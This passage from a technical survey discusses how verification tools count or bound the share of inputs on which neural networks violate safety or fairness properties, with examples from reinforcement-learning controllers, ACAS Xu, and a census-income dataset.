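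Larger controllers show the same limit. For a moon-lander controller with eight inputs, widening the range of one velocity fourfold raised the number of polytopes from 38 to 159 and the time from 34 to 135 seconds. For Dubinsrejoin, a task whose network has two layers of 256 neurons, the tool needed 61 polytopes for one range of a velocity. When Zhang and colleagues widened that range by half, the tool covered only 57.6% of the correct region with 1,002 polytopes in 21 minutes. Coverage is a share of the region where the network is correct, so the remaining 42.4% does not consist of violating inputs.

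For nine ACAS Xu networks, Li and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on the probability of violating a property when inputs follow a Gaussian distribution instead of a uniform one. The property, as they state it, is that the network must not choose "clear of conflict". The violation probability is between 0 and 1.5% for network 1-6 and between 2.8% and 7.7% for network 3-1, so 1-6 is certainly better by this measure. But most of the intervals overlap, so the bounds determine the order of only four of the 36 pairs. A hundred thousand random samples would estimate each probability to within 0.2 percentage points at 95% confidence, and a network this small can process them in seconds. Sampling is therefore the better tool for ranking networks with five inputs. The proof is useful when someone needs a bound that holds without a confidence level.

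Li and colleagues also tested copies of the networks that were trained to imitate the originals but used a different activation function. The copy of network 3-1 violates the property with a probability of at most 1.4%, which is at most half the original's minimum. A copy can therefore have a substantially different violation probability from the original, and a verifier can prove the difference when the networks have few inputs.

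### Counting a controller's unsafe inputs

Reinforcement learning trains a network, called a policy, by trial and error to choose actions that earn a reward. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, argued that total reward gives too little information about a policy's safety and proposed safety measures based on interval analysis, which calculates a range that contains every output the network can produce from a given range of inputs. ProVe, a tool from the same line of work, divides the input region until the output ranges show that each piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, or until the pieces reach a minimum size. The share of the region in unsafe pieces is the violation rate, the name for v in this literature.

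Marzari and colleagues formalized this as a counting problem, #DNN-Verification. Their exact algorithm uses an ordinary verifier to check whether a region contains a violation and whether it contains an input that satisfies the property. If it contains both, the algorithm halves the region and checks each half in the same way. They prove that the problem is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, and their exact algorithm quickly becomes infeasible for realistic networks.

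Their approximate version, CountingProVe, examines only one small part of the region per run:

1. Find some violating inputs by sampling and cut the region at their median along one input, so that each half should contain about half of the violations.
2. Keep one half, chosen at random, and repeat until the exact algorithm can finish on what remains.
3. After s cuts, multiply the remaining count by 2^s to estimate the total, then divide by a safety factor 2^β.
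4. Repeat the whole procedure t times and report the lowest result.

The result holds even if the cuts don't divide the violations evenly. The algorithm keeps each half with probability one half, so the estimate before the safety factor is correct on average wherever the cuts fall. By Markov's inequality, the probability that this estimate exceeds the true count by a factor of more than 2^β is at most 2^-β. The lowest of t independent results is too high only if all of them are, which has probability at most 2^(-βt). With β = 1 and t = 10, that is less than 0.1%.

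This guarantees only a lower limit on v, so a result near zero does not show that a policy is safe. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that CountingProVe's estimates are also poor when v is below about 1%, and therefore uses a formal verifier in such cases.

"Violation rate" does not always refer to the same quantity. *Curriculum Learning for Safe Mapless Navigation* (2021) uses ProVe to evaluate robot policies but describes the rate as the percentage of properties that cause a violation. By that wording, a policy that breaks each of four properties on 1% of inputs would score 100%.

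Memory adds another difficulty, because the policy's action then depends on a hidden state carried from step to step as well as on the current observation. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents RNN-ProVe, which estimates the share of hidden states that lead to a violation. Its error margin has to cover both random sampling and the mistakes of a classifier that the method trains on histories. In the paper's example, about 21,000 queries give a margin of five percentage points with 99.9% confidence. That is enough to detect a policy that is unsafe in 20% of hidden states, but not to distinguish 2% from zero.

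### What researchers did with the rates

Marzari and colleagues suggest using violation rates to select the safest of several networks and to guide training. The violating inputs could be added to the training data or used in a shield, which blocks unsafe actions. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* makes several such comparisons on two tasks.

In Jumping World, an agent crosses a grid towards a target and must avoid randomly placed obstacles. Its network has eight inputs: two noisy coordinates for its own position, four obstacle sensors and two coordinates for the target. The safety requirement is never to move towards an obstacle that a sensor detects. In the second task, mapless navigation, a wheeled robot has to reach a target. Its network has 17 inputs: 15 lidar distances to the nearest obstacle in different directions and two polar coordinates for the target's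 position.

The researchers mapped v over the Jumping World grid at different stages of training. During the last 60 training updates of one policy, v fell by more than half in a cell near the bottom left and rose elevenfold in a cell near the top right, while the average over the whole grid fell by less than a tenth. Comparing only the overall v would suggest that little had changed, although a fix for the early failures would have targeted the wrong corner. The researchers see the same risk in retraining a policy near its known violations, because the unsafe region may move elsewhere.

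They also compared network sizes, using the four best policies of each size. In navigation, the average rate was 1.69% for two layers of 32 neurons and 4.59% for six layers of 256. They conclude that small networks may be preferable for safety-critical tasks. The largest size has a clearly higher average, but the three smaller sizes average between 1.7% and 2.5% with spreads of more than one percentage point, so their order could be due to chance. The choice of activation function had no consistent effect. Swish had the lowest rate in Jumping World and the highest in navigation.

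*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023) uses the rate during training. When the agent enters a state covered by a safety property, the method samples inputs around that state and adds the share of unsafe decisions to the training cost. It estimates the share from samples because running a verifier at every step would take too long. Unlike a rate over the whole region, this estimate focuses on inputs around states that the agent visits.

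### Does a higher rate mean more collisions?

Jumping World tests this directly because the agent always moves to the cell it chooses, so every violation of the requirement is a collision. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* ran 25 policies for about 120,000 actions each, and none collided. ProVe still found average violation rates of 0.05% to 0.09% for the five training runs that produced these policies.

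If the agents' inputs were uniformly distributed, those rates would mean 60 to 108 collisions per policy. Even if an obstacle were next to the agent in only one step out of ten, there would be 6 to 11 collisions. There were none in 120,000 actions, so if we treat the actions as independent, the failure rate per action is below 0.0025% with 95% confidence. The violation rate therefore overstates the failure rate by a factor of at least 20.

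The comparison shows, as the paper argues, that verification finds unsafe inputs that extensive testing misses. It also shows that v is a poor estimate of how often these agents fail. The failure rate in use depends on the operational profile. Because a policy's actions influence which inputs it encounters next, retraining changes that profile as well as the set of violations.

For the robot, the paper lists results for nine policies trained with PPO or TD3. The last column gives the collision rate when each run started near one of the policy's own violating inputs.

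| Policy | Violation rate | Collisions in ordinary runs | Collisions from near a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, run 0 | 1.4% | 2% | 23% |
| PPO, run 1 | 1.9% | 1% | 17% |
| PPO, run 2 | 2.8% | 2% | 21% |
| PPO, run 3 | 2.1% | 1% | 20% |
| PPO, run 4 | 0.8% | 1% | 19% |
| TD3, run 0 | 6.5% | 2% | 34% |
| TD3, run 1 | 1.0% | 1% | 12% |
| TD3, run 2 | 2.1% | 1% | 19% |
| TD3, run 3 | 4.5% | 1% | 26% |

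The violation rate varies eightfold, but every policy collides in 1% or 2% of ordinary runs. Two policies with violation rates of 0.8% and 4.5% have the same collision rate. The two measures could still be related, because the researchers kept only policies with at most 3% collisions, which leaves little variation to explain. The violation rate better predicts collisions in runs that start near a violation, with a rank correlation of 0.73 across the nine policies. Most of that correlation comes from the four TD3 policies, which rank in the same order on both measures. For the five PPO policies, the correlation is only 0.2.

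A bad action does not always cause a collision, since 66% to 88% of the runs that started near a violation ended without a collision. The robot can correct a mistake at the next step. Collisions can also occur without a violation, because the listed properties cover only some of the ways the robot can hit something.

The locations of the violations seem more useful than their share. Starting a policy near its own violations raised its collision rate roughly tenfold or more. To check whether these places were difficult for any policy, the researchers started the other four PPO policies near run 0's violations. Those policies collided in only 1% to 3% of runs, about as often as usual. A developer could therefore use a policy's own violating inputs as starting points for tests, but would have to find new ones for every new version.

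### Distance and bearing, or position?

Changing the coordinates changes v here too, as it does for pixels on two brightness scales, but here the effect can be worked out by hand. Suppose the other aircraft can be anywhere in a flat disc of radius R around one's own. If every distance and every bearing is equally likely, the aircraft is within a tenth of R in 10% of cases. If every position is equally likely, the share is 1%, because a disc with a tenth of the radius has a hundredth of the area.

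The choice between uniform distances and uniform positions can reverse a ranking of controllers. Suppose one controller fails whenever the other aircraft is closer than 0.1R, and a second fails whenever it is farther away than 0.95R. With uniform distances, the violating fractions are 10% and 5%, so the second controller looks better. With uniform positions, they are 1% and 9.75%, so the first looks better.

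Switching from distances to positions can at most double a fraction, but switching the other way can raise it from v to √v. For example, the fraction for failures within a hundredth of the range rises from 0.01% to 1%. The largest increases therefore affect close encounters, where a wrong advisory matters most. Air traffic control keeps aircraft apart, so neither choice describes real traffic, and estimating the failure rate requires recorded or simulated encounters.

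The robot's lidar readings have a similar problem. Drawing all 15 distances uniformly and independently would put an obstacle within a tenth of the sensor's range in 79% of scans. Neighbouring readings would also be unrelated, whereas a real wall makes them similar. Even with only 17 inputs, uniform draws begin to resemble the static produced by drawing an image's pixels uniformly.

### Tables with impossible people

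A network that predicts income or credit risk from a person's record may also have only a dozen or so inputs, but many of them are categories. No value lies between "married" and "divorced", so volume has no meaning for that column. A program that stored the categories as the numbers 1 to 4 and sampled the whole interval would mostly test values that match no category. For categories, the right measure is the number of violating combinations divided by the total number of combinations.

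Many of those combinations are impossible. Suppose a table has columns for sex (male or female), marital status (single, married, divorced or widowed) and role in the household (husband, wife, child or other). In a uniform draw, half of the records contain a husband or a wife. Only one in eight of these is also married and has the matching sex, so 44% of all draws are impossible. Each further column linked to others in this way raises that share. Uniform sampling also gives rare combinations, such as a teenager with a doctorate, the same weight as common ones.

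Baluta and colleagues excluded some meaningless inputs when they used NPAQ, their counting tool for binarized networks, to test fairness. They trained four networks on the UCI Adult dataset, which has 48,842 census records with 14 attributes each, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They encoded each record in 66 binary features. The race column has five categories and takes three bits, which allow eight codes, so they added a constraint that excludes the three unused codes. The constraint still allows implausible combinations of valid codes.

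NPAQ then counted how often the prediction changes if only one sensitive attribute changes. These are the results for sex:

| Network | Same prediction | Higher income predicted for the man | Higher income predicted for the woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block of 100 neurons | 89.17% | 9.13% | 2.07% |
| Two blocks, 50 and 20 | 74.94% | 18.69% | 6.58% |
| Two blocks, 100 and 50 | 80.04% | 9.34% | 12.11% |
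| Three blocks, 200, 100 and 100 | 83.86% | 5.84% | 10.19% |

NPAQ's default guarantee is too loose to establish most of these differences. The actual errors are probably much smaller than it allows, because the three separately counted shares in each row sum to between 99.9% and 101.5%. For the second network, counts with a much stricter guarantee differed by only about 10%.

So two of the networks favour men and two favour women, although all four learned from the same data. One possible reason is that 66 binary features allow up to 7 × 10^19 combinations, about 10^15 for every record in the dataset. Nearly all the people counted are unlike anyone in the training data, so the data hardly constrains how a network treats them. By this measure, even a network trained on a table with 14 columns does not have few inputs.

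According to Baluta and colleagues, FairSquare, a fairness verifier from 2017, calculates a weighted volume, so each part of the input space can count in proportion to how common people with those characteristics are. They object that FairSquare's result is guaranteed to be accurate only in the limit, with no error bound after a finite time.

Weighting input combinations by how common they are can greatly change how two networks compare. Suppose one lending network treats men and women differently only if they are under 25 and have a doctorate, and another only if they are between 35 and 44 with secondary education. With five age bands and four levels of education, each network discriminates in one of 20 combinations, or 5%. If the first group makes up 0.02% of applicants and the second 8%, the second network discriminates 400 times as often.

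A lender who wants to know how many customers are affected needs the share weighted by frequency. But a rare group has the same claim to fair treatment as a common one, and discrimination against it barely affects the weighted total. Reporting the share separately for each group avoids this problem, provided the groups contain only people who could exist.

Baluta and colleagues also measured one property under two input models, though for images instead of tables. They trained networks on small black-and-white digits to give a chosen answer whenever a trigger pattern appears in the image. For one network, the trigger worked on 77.70% of test digits but on only 0.19% of all possible images that contain it. They compared the two measures for 20 combinations of network design and chosen answer, each with up to three stages of training. In only ten of the 20 was the attack most successful at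 the same stage by both measures.
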